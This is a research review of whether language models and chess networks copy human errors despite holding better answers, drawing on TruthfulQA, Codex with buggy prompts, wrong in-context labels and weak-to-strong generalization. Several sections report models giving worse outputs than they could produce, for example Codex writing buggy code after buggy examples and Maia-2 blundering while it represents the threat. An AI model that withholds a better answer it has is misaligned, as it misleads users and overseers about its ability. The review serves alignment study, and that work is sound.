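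From the normal starting position, adding the vector helped very little. Karvonen suggests that the training games, with an average rating of 1,690, were above the model's level. If so, simulating a person would not make the model play worse here.

### The same position at different ratings

Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, takes the players' ratings as an input. An experimenter can therefore keep the position fixed and change the ratings to see what move it predicts for players of different strengths. Maia-2 is designed to simulate humans, so the open question is whether it still represents the better move internally when it imitates a weak player.

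Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the engine's best move at some higher rating. They count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. They then trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96 percent accurate on average, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating groups, so Maia-2 still represents threats when it plays like a beginner and its move doesn't address them.

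A network can represent a threat without having found the right reply, so Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. On positions that this layer had not seen in training, accuracy at ratings below 1,200 rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The retraining may have taught the layer some new chess, but most of the improvement remained when they trained it only on internal states from the highest rating and applied it to the lower ones. In another test, they left the last layer unchanged and amplified internal features related to the concept overlooked in the blunder. This raised accuracy to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when they amplified random features.

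In these positions, Maia-2 predicts that weak players choose the blunder more often than any other move, but a better move can be recovered from the same internal state. Jiao and colleagues included only positions that the network solves when set to a high rating, so the 82.8 percent doesn't measure how often a better move can be recovered when beginners make mistakes in ordinary games.

Some evidence suggests that the rating changes the network's internal computation as well as its final choice of move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a newer eight-layer network that also takes a rating. Litman switched off each of its 128 attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the heads that mattered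 lay deeper in the network. The average shift was 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer for moves that attack the king and queen at once, and 0.21 to 0.32 for blunders. A network imitating a weak player may therefore skip some of the computation it would do when imitating a strong one. If so, there is part of the better answer that it could compute but hasn't.

*UniMaia* (2026) describes a network that takes the rating from a text prompt. Its move probabilities change smoothly with the stated rating, except at ratings far below those in its training data, where it partly returns to stronger play. This is probably because UniMaia is built on a frozen copy of a strong chess network, which has more influence where there were few training examples of weak play.

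### How a copy can beat the players it copies

A human simulator can also play better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games from 2023, with player ratings capped at 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models again saw only the moves and results.

How well such a model plays depends on the sampling temperature, τ. The sampler raises the probability of each move to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. At τ = 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. When τ is near zero, it almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

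At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500, roughly 500 and 200 points above their caps. (The paper also gives about 1,450 for the first model.) They beat their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1,500 did not beat its cap.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 players find the best move in a position, while the other 60 spread evenly over six different errors. Each error then has a probability of 10 percent. In a second position, 45 players find the best move and the other 55 all make the same mistake. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly would find the best move as often as this:

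| Temperature | 40% find it, six scattered errors | 45% find it, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first position, players' errors are scattered across many moves, and the best move is the most common one even though most players miss it. Always playing the most common move therefore works like a vote that picks the best move. In the second position, more players find the best move, but even more make the same mistake, so the most common move is wrong. Lowering the temperature there makes the model worse because it plays that wrong move more often.

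Zhang and colleagues prove that some step of this kind is necessary. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect copy sampled at a temperature of 1 has an expected score equal to the players' average, which can't exceed the best player's score. For the model capped at 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. Winning chances improved by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. We'd expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player.

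Zhang and colleagues suggest that the highest cap failed because a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. They support this with the finding that players' moves became less varied as the cap rose, though they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which are mostly openings and endgames. Alternatively, a network of this size may be able to reach a rating of only about 1,500 when it has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Both of the lower-capped models ended up near that rating, and Karvonen's model of the same size also apparently played below the average level of its training games. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

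The most common human move is a human answer, even if no single player would have chosen it in every position. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperatures remove errors, and say their results are no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Their match results average over all kinds of positions, so testing whether the model ever plays a different move from the majority would require looking separately at positions where most players make the same mistake.

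### Other ways past a shared error

Voting is one of several ways a model can outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three, using invented facts and artificial experts who wrote paragraphs about them. In the first test, each of 100 experts had only 20 percent of the facts right and made errors at random. After training on their paragraphs, GPT-2, an early language model, answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

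This kind of vote fails if most people share a misconception, but those who know better may write about the subject more often. Suppose the 45 people with the right answer write two texts each, and the 55 who are wrong write one each. Then 90 of the 145 texts, or 62 percent, contain the right answer. In Abreu and colleagues' second test, each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. The model still became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

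Chess players have to move even in positions they don't understand, whereas doctors can choose what to write articles about. Articles by specialists might therefore correct an error that most doctors make. These articles would help less if the model learned mainly from patients' records, which every doctor has to write.

In the third test, the model had to combine two facts when no single expert knew both. A larger model, with a billion parameters, answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple baseline. When it first wrote down the connecting fact, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. No expert could have supplied those answers, so the model went beyond each individual source. But the experts never stated anything false, so the test included no cases where the model's own inference conflicted with a mistake that people share.

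### Learning from an engine

Developers can also replace the human labels altogether. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games but ignored the moves people chose. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. Their networks learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead.

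The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299, perhaps because programs rarely resign and punish small mistakes more severely. Stockfish, with the time limit used for labelling, was rated 2,713 against programs, so the network was still weaker than the engine that labelled its training data.

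Even a version with 9 million parameters, less than a fifth the size of the models in *Transcendence*, reached a rating of 2,054 against programs. Network size alone therefore can't explain why the *Transcendence* models played so much worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using human rather than engine labels, because Ruoss and colleagues also gave their networks the board directly and measured ratings against different opponents.

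A network trained on engine evaluations learns to predict what Stockfish would estimate in 50 milliseconds, including any mistakes. Strictly speaking, then, it too simulates its source rather than directly reporting how good a position is. This hardly matters in chess, because Stockfish with that time limit solved 99.8 percent of the test puzzles.

### From the chessboard to a question

The 2024 models no longer show how well a model can play by imitating humans. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter model on more than a billion human games. It beat every other public model tested that had also learned without rewards, preference training or search, including one with 13 times as many parameters. But Karvonen's result depended on a difference between what the model did and what it could do, not on strong play. *Playing Dumb* found such a difference in another network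 two years later.

These chess networks are all far smaller than a modern assistant, and most of them can't hold a conversation. Karvonen's models continue a list of moves, and Maia-2 receives a board and two ratings. Badanin's finished model accepts requests in words, and one prompt raised the share of games in which it castled queenside from 13 to 94 percent, but that was a request for a style of play, not for the best move. In a survey of related work, Badanin describes Queen, a 2026 system that connects a chess network to a language model, plays at 2,697 Elo and explains its moves. Systems like this would let an experimenter ask for the best move in ordinary language and compare the reply with an engine's.

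The models that Karvonen, Zhang and their colleagues studied also had no post-training. An assistant rewarded for correct answers may have learned to give its best answer by default, whatever the surrounding text suggests about the writer.

A chess game is unusually informative about its players because every move is evidence of their strength. A short question about a treatment gives much less evidence about who would be answering, so a model has to fall back on some default, and the chess experiments can't show what that default is. They are more relevant to prompts that already contain mistakes, such as a half-written program with several bugs, because the model can again infer a weak author and continue in the same way.

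## Experiments on whether models repeat human mistakes in text and code

In chess, experimenters can use an engine to check which move was better. For ordinary questions and programs, they have mostly chosen subjects that many people get wrong but reference works get right, or deliberately put mistakes in the prompt. The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models much weaker than today's.

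### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They distinguished two kinds of false answer that a model might give. The first is a mistake that nothing in its training encouraged, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. The second, which they call an imitative falsehood, occurs when web pages often repeat a false claim, because a model trained to predict web pages lowers its loss by repeating the claim too.

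They tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 questions without testing them.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a single human participant. The participant answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and about two minutes for each. The 94 percent therefore shows that the right answers were easy to look up, but it is a poor estimate of how often the public gets them right. A good simulation of this participant would have scored well, so if GPT-3 was simulating anyone, it was the people who repeat false claims on the web about things like broken mirrors and cracked knuckles.

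An answer such as "no comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Only 21 percent of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt had a large effect on truthfulness but no significant effect on that share. The encouraging prompt seems mainly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones. If GPT-3 could have given many more correct answers, we might expect some prompt to elicit them.

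Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues explain that larger models predict their training text better, including its misconceptions. The mirror example suggests another explanation, that small models often say nothing definite enough to be false. But larger models also did worse when they chose among supplied answers, where vagueness doesn't help.

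Lin and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so the wording of the questions could also have caused the errors. But larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones, even though GPT-Neo/J wasn't used to select the questions. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. These results make imitation a good explanation for many of the false answers, but they don't establish that the models had better answers available. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" a better answer.

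### What a high score means now

The decline with size did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduces a revised version of the test and reports that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often get the highest scores.

They revised TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version because a program could pass the old one without reading the questions. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent accuracy from the answer options alone. The new version offers one true and one false answer to each question, but it has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, again without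 the questions. Negations helped it most, probably because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues offer a subset of 476 of the 790 pairs on which these features are almost useless.

So a model could get part of its score by learning that the answer with "no" in it is usually right. Cleaning the data would remove much of that problem, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model reports what it knows, because a model simulating a well-read person would give the same answers. Lin and colleagues supplied a source for every reference answer, often a Wikipedia page. TruthfulQA can expose a model that imitates badly informed people. According to Namjoo and colleagues, current models come close to the human score on the two-answer version, so the benchmark now exposes less of this imitation than it did in 2021.

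### Faulty code after faulty code

Buggy code suggests a careless programmer, just as a weak opening suggests a weak chess player. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested whether Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public Python code, writes worse code after seeing buggy examples. Each prompt contained three solved programming problems followed by a new one. In one version, all three solutions were correct; in the other, each had a subtle bug, such as counting one step too far. Automatic tests checked the model's solutions to 158 new problems.

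Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. It attributes the widening gap to unwanted imitation, since buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code.

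To distinguish this from incompetence, Chen and colleagues count a model as misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, could have produced the preferred one, and could tell which one the user wanted. As evidence that Codex could have done better, they cite the better code it wrote after clean examples. For the last condition, they assume that a little extra training would let Codex recognise the instruction to write correct code. They think it unlikely that Codex did worse just because the buggy examples were unfamiliar, since its training code came from GitHub, which is full of such bugs.

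This experiment tests for human simulation more directly than TruthfulQA does, because it changes only the quality of the preceding code and keeps the new problem and its correct solutions the same. A model that isn't simulating a human should write its best program each time.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much larger drop, but it is weaker evidence of imitation. Four small code models had to complete unfinished programs. They produced a working program in 41.1 to 54.9 percent of attempts when the code they were given was sound, in 0.5 to 3.1 percent when it contained a potential bug, and in 3.9 to 9.3 percent when they were given none of the program. The model has to work around the bug for the program to run correctly, and a direct reporter might also fail to do that. In some cases the models' usual completions stayed the same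 despite the bug. In others, a model may have detected the bug and changed its completions without finding one that worked.

All of these models had learned only to predict text and code. Developers now often train coding assistants with checkable rewards as well, which should weaken the tendency to continue bugs, though we can't know by how much without testing. Chen and colleagues published their prompts, so it would be easy to repeat the experiment on a current model. The results would be more reliable with new bugs, since newer models may have trained on the published ones.

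### Wrong labels in the examples

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examined the internal workings of models while they copied errors. The models classified texts, for example financial news as positive or negative. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples, whose labels were either all correct or systematically swapped. Swapping the labels lowered the average accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, from 65.5 to 37.4 percent across 14 datasets. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples pointed to, so it was copying the error and not just becoming less accurate.

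A network builds up its answer layer by layer. Halawi and colleagues applied GPT-J's final output step to the state after each earlier layer to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. Accuracy with correct and swapped labels was similar up to about layer 13, then diverged. Stopping after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4 to 47.7 percent and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct labels. Removing five attention heads that attend to the earlier wrong labels closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap on average.

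The effect varied considerably between models. Stopping early gained less than one percentage point in the larger GPT-NeoX, but in Llama 2, stopping after layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets. Instruction-tuned versions of three models (trained further to follow instructions) showed the same pattern as the originals. All these models are small by current standards, and today's assistants might treat wrong examples differently.

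The copying may also be sensible, since a user who labels positive reviews "negative" 40 times in a row may want them labelled that way. Halawi and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing random labels and a mixture of correct and swapped labels, which give the model no consistent convention to follow. GPT-J's accuracy still fell, by 15 percentage points with random labels and 12 with the mixture, and stopping early still helped.

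So some models have a better answer partway through their computation and then move away from it, as we'd expect of a human simulator. But the wrong labels were made by shuffling, so they don't reflect what people believe, and copying from the text they're given is a more general behavior than predicting what a person would say.

### Simulated people who know too much

If a model simulated people in every respect, it would reproduce their limits as well as their opinions. Several experiments have explicitly asked models to reproduce these limits, and the models have often failed.

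In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) gave models prompts written as records of an experiment. A record might state that Ms. Olson was asked a question and leave her answer for the model to fill in. By varying the names, they simulated many participants and asked them ten general-knowledge questions, such as the melting temperature of aluminium. Real people's answers to such questions vary widely. With one of the later GPT-3 models, most simulated participants answered all ten exactly right, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, which Aher and colleagues call hyper-accuracy. When they asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old girl estimates the length of a journey to the moon, the girl divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 166 days.

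The results are even clearer for memory, and they come from recent models. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, people could repeat a list of 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20 without error. Wang and colleagues then told the models to act like human participants, and in another version also reminded them that people have limited memory and make mistakes. On the digit task, the first instruction made no difference, while the reminder made a few models more human-like. The prompts made many of the models consistently more human-like only when the task was to retell a story.

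Taking the information away worked better. Wang and colleagues had the models condense what they had read into four short notes and then answer from the notes alone. The models' scores moved much closer to people's, although the models didn't always forget the same things people did.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* claims more broadly that models struggle to "unknow" what they know when they play a less knowledgeable person. It also says that base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than real people do. The paper gives no measurements for either claim, so both are weaker evidence than the memory results.

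One reason for the difference may be that people write down their misconceptions more often than their memory lapses, so a model trained on text could be better at reproducing misconceptions. Someone who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may say so on a forum, but people rarely write about forgetting the eighth digit of a list. The digits also stayed in the model's input throughout, so copying them was easy. By contrast, the record of the patient with the recurring infection doesn't state that treatment B is better, so a model would have to infer it. The memory tasks show that models don't share every human limit, but they are weak evidence of what a model does when the better answer requires an inference that most people miss.

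### Human-like choices

Experiments on choices come closer to asking for a best action. Aher and colleagues simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split ten dollars and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones. The largest model tested on this game predicted that players would reject offers much as real people do, while smaller models' predictions did not depend on the size of the offer. The largest model also predicted that men would accept two dollars from a woman 60 percent of the time, but that women would accept the same offer from a man only 20 percent of the time. Human studies have repeatedly found differences between men and women in this game, but not always the same ones.

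Aher and colleagues also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 people continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants. The difference could be due to chance. Because the model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's study, they also wrote a new scenario of the same kind to guard against recall.

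The comparison with people comes out differently from one behaviour to the next:

| Behaviour | People | Models | Human tendency in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting very unfair offers | Usually reject | Simulated players usually reject | Shared |
| Obeying to the last shock | 65% | 75% of simulated participants | Shared, perhaps stronger |
| Stating popular falsehoods | 6%, one participant with internet access | 42%, best GPT-3 model in 2021 | Stronger than in this participant |
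| Misjudging factual quantities | Widely spread estimates | Mostly exact from late GPT-3 models onwards | Largely absent |
| Forgetting digits | After about 7 | None forgotten in lists of 20 | Absent |

Aher and colleagues cite two other early studies, both from 2022, that suggest models share some of people's weaknesses in reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's mistakes on reasoning tests resembled people's intuitive answers. Dasgupta and colleagues found that models often failed on abstract problems that people also fail, such as those that conflict with knowledge of the world.

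These models are several generations old, and a more basic limitation is that the simulated games don't distinguish human simulation from direct reporting. The models had to predict what Ms. Huang did with an offer from Mr. Wagner, and a direct reporter that understood people would also predict that she turned down two dollars. A better test would be to ask the same model what Ms. Huang should do to end up with as much money as possible. A direct reporter would predict that she rejects the offer but advise her to accept it. Advice to reject it would suggest human simulation.

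The wording of such questions matters even for simulation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* warns that when people say what they will do, they often express a wish or an intention that they don't carry out. It recommends asking a simulated person what they have just done instead. A user who asks a base model "what would you do?" may therefore get what a human intends to do, which can differ from what the human would do as well as from the best action.

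### The author a model infers

The same paper offers a way to understand how a model can copy bugs and yet fail to forget. It treats a base model as a mixture of authors. Let c be the text so far, u the text that comes next, and z the state of whoever is writing, including what they believe and want. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The term p(z | c) is the probability of each kind of author given the text so far, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that such an author would write u next. The model's prediction is an average over the kinds of author who might be writing, weighted by how probable each one is.

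To see what this implies for Codex, suppose (with invented figures) that 80 percent of programmers are careful and put a bug in 10 percent of their functions, while the other 20 percent are careless and put a bug in half of theirs. Without any earlier code from the author, the probability that a function has a bug is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 18 percent. After three buggy functions by the same author, the probability that the author is careless rises to 97 percent, and the probability of a bug in the next function rises to 49 percent. After three clean functions, the probability of a bug in the next one falls to 12 percent. A model that predicts these frequencies well will write much worse code after the buggy functions, even though it could still produce the careful programmer's version.

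This would also explain why the gap grew with size, if larger models were better at noticing subtle bugs. But the attention heads that Halawi and colleagues found can copy a wrong label even if the model makes no estimate of who wrote it, and the two mechanisms may produce the same outputs.

Post-training appears to change which author a model writes as by default. The paper on persona mixtures compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and scored how closely their replies, taken as a group, resembled human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and the instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. In one example, the models played a traveller with a private list of wishes, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model answered that they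 were fine, while the instruction-tuned model immediately brought up the traveller's wish for outdoor seating.

Hyper-accuracy fits the same explanation. It was absent from the earlier GPT models that Aher and colleagues tested, and they suspect that training for truthfulness introduced it. Newer models also differ in size and training data, so post-training may not be the only cause. It does not remove the influence of the prompt either, since Halawi and colleagues' instruction-tuned models still copied wrong labels. An assistant may answer a plain question as a well-informed author would, but imitate a careless author when the prompt contains that author's work.

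### When a copied error shows that the model knew better

In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 produced the answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model was imitating what a human would say or lacked the correct information. An experimenter could also have the model predict the result of a trial in which some heart attack patients coughed and others didn't. A prediction of no benefit would show that the model had information its first answer left out.

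The Codex experiment already includes a comparison of this kind, because the same model wrote better code after clean examples than after buggy ones. But averages over many problems don't show which ones the model could have solved. To find out, an experimenter would need to sample the same problem many times under both prompts. If the model's code passes its tests in 90 of 100 attempts after clean examples but in only 40 of 100 after buggy ones, ignorance can't easily explain the drop, though distraction still could. To test for distraction, the experimenter could replace the buggy examples with correct code that is just as unusual. If the model's code then passes about 90 times again, the bugs themselves caused the drop.

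## Experiments with wrong labels and with human approval as the reward

The buggy examples in the Codex experiment were part of the prompt, so they affected the next program but didn't change the model. Mistakes in training labels do change the model, so they can affect every answer it gives later. The loss arithmetic suggests that a model will copy its labellers' mistakes if it can predict them and mostly ignore them if it can't. Testing this requires a labeller who is often wrong, a model that could do better, and correct answers for scoring both.

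### A small model teaches a large one

In 2023 people still knew more than language models about most subjects, so it was hard to find tasks on which the human labellers were the weaker party. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got round this by using a small model as the labeller, or weak supervisor. They trained it on correct answers and then had it label new questions, some of them wrongly. A larger model, the student, learned from those labels. They also trained a separate copy of the large model on the true answers and used its accuracy as the ceiling. Each student's score was the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that it covered:

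share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 60 percent of the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also score 60 percent and recover none of the gap.

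All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | Share of gap recovered | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks, such as judging answers to science questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were close in size | Fell |
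| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. Training rewarded them only for matching the supervisor's labels, yet they correctly answered many questions that the supervisor got wrong. This supports the optimists' view that a capable model may learn the task its labeller was attempting instead of the labeller's habits. But the students did worst at predicting human preferences, which is the task a reward model performs when human approval is the reward.

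### Which mistakes the student copied

The share recovered doesn't determine how many mistakes a student copied. If the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the student answers 72 correctly, the student may have kept all 60 correct answers, corrected 12 mistakes and repeated the other 28. Or it may have changed five of the correct answers to wrong ones, corrected 17 mistakes and repeated 23. An experimenter has to look separately at the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong, because only on those does copying the supervisor give a different answer from answering correctly. Even then, a repeated mistake may only mean that the question was hard. The ceiling model gets 20 questions wrong without having seen the supervisor's labels, and many of them are probably among the same 40.

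Burns and colleagues therefore measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. The two agreed more often than the supervisor was right, so the students must have shared some of its mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The capacity to imitate a labeller evidently isn't enough to make a model do so, at least when the labeller is a small model and the training is short.

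The copying also came late. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and five on the preference task, but only someone with the true answers could know when to stop. The better rule formed first and further training partly replaced it, although optimists had suggested that training might favour whichever rule forms first. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, a student trained this way should eventually imitate the supervisor perfectly.

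To counter this, they tried what they call a confidence loss, which encourages the student to stand by its own answers. Let w be the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes" and v the student's current verdict, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The student then trains towards

target = (1 − α) × w + α × v

where α sets how much the student's own verdict counts. Suppose the supervisor leans towards "no" with w = 0.4, but the student's verdict is "yes". Plain training pulls the student towards 0.4. If α is 0.75, the highest value used for the largest students, the target is 0.85.

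With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this formula raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. The formula reinforces the student's answer even when it is wrong, so it helps only if the student starts out with the better answer. On chess, a different method worked. The small supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which trained a larger one, and so on up to the largest.

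Another result suggests that students had learned more than their answers showed. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a large student model on the supervisor's labels, then fitted a probe to its activations using the true answers. The probe was 78 percent accurate on average, noticeably better than the student's own answers. A probe on the same model before that training reached 72 percent, and a model trained fully on true answers reached 82 percent. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, while teaching it to give worse answers. But the probe was fitted using true answers that the student never saw, so part of its advantage may have come from them.

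### Mistakes that are easy to predict

As an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every question, depending on the supervisor's label, and then asked the student for its own answer. The student could now match the label by repeating the stated opinion. With plain training, the average share recovered fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80 percent to 4.6 percent, although results on a few tasks were still fairly good.

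A simpler experiment, using small classifiers that read a language model's internal features, varied how predictable the mistakes were while keeping their number the same. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could predict exactly where the supervisor would be wrong, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues flipped the same number of correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a related test on full models, they put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, and the students learned that pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes. These results agree with the loss arithmetic.

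Results with small supervisors may not carry over to people, mainly because a student from the GPT-4 family has been pretrained on human text and should find popular misconceptions much easier to predict than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and say that their set-up only partly captures the human simulator failure.

They also point out that the pretraining text contained human answers to many of the same kinds of questions. A large model could therefore beat a small, poorly performing supervisor and recover most of the gap by answering as a well-read person would.

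An experiment with pictures avoids part of this second problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the students were vision models pretrained on images without labels, so they can't have succeeded by remembering human labels from pretraining. The supervisor classified 56.6 percent of pictures correctly, and the best student classified 64.2 percent correctly. The ceiling was 74.9 percent, so the student recovered 41.5 percent of the gap. The added-opinion test suggests that a model would do much worse if its teachers' errors were easy to predict.

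### Other models and human teachers

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the main experiment with open models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. All the models were almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of those 21. That could be due to chance, but the original experiments had also found little benefit for models this close in size. Other changes, including having the student relabel its own training data, gave no consistent improvement.

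EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap comes from what the ceiling model learned from the true labels, and a student that falls short of the ceiling isn't failing to use knowledge it has. Burns and colleagues treat the ceiling as roughly what the large model knows. They support this with the finding that, for their largest models, five worked examples in the prompt did about as well on many tasks as training on the true answers. Five examples can't teach a model much science, so the ceiling probably does reflect existing knowledge in those models, though it may not in an eight-billion-parameter model.

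Choosing between "yes" and "no" is also simpler than giving advice. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, had small models write full solutions to school maths problems, write database queries and reply to instructions. Larger models trained on these answers did better than the small models, but clearly worse than copies trained on correct answers, because they had also learned to make the small models' mistakes.

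Ye and colleagues then used human teachers. Workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each. Asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, one worker described an uncharted wood. A model trained on the workers' answers explained the term correctly, and a worker who compared the two answers chose the model's. Workers preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence on more than 20 percent of the instructions.

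Labels from hurried workers are closer to real post-training than a small model's labels are, but the workers probably make different errors from one another. Few of them would independently mistake a random forest for woodland, whereas the doctors in the medical example all miss the same pattern. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce the errors people make when a task is too hard for them, and propose using harder subjects such as competition maths.

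### When training makes a model worse

Erroneous human supervision can also leave a model worse than it was before post-training, according to Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cites an experiment from *Critique Fine-Tuning* by Wang, Yue and Chen (2025). Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 50,000 questions with answers from a collection of educational and quiz websites. They give the share of wrong answers as over half in one place and about 44 percent in another. The training lowered the model's average score on six maths tests from 37.4 to 20.2 percent.

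The supervision wasn't purely human, however. Language models had extracted the answers from the websites and rewritten them, so nobody can say how many of the errors came from people. Something besides wrong answers must also have hurt performance, perhaps the style or length of the solutions. The base model scored 85.4 percent on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. Training on the raw answers lowered this to 59.5 percent, but training on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct also lowered it, to 70.8 percent.

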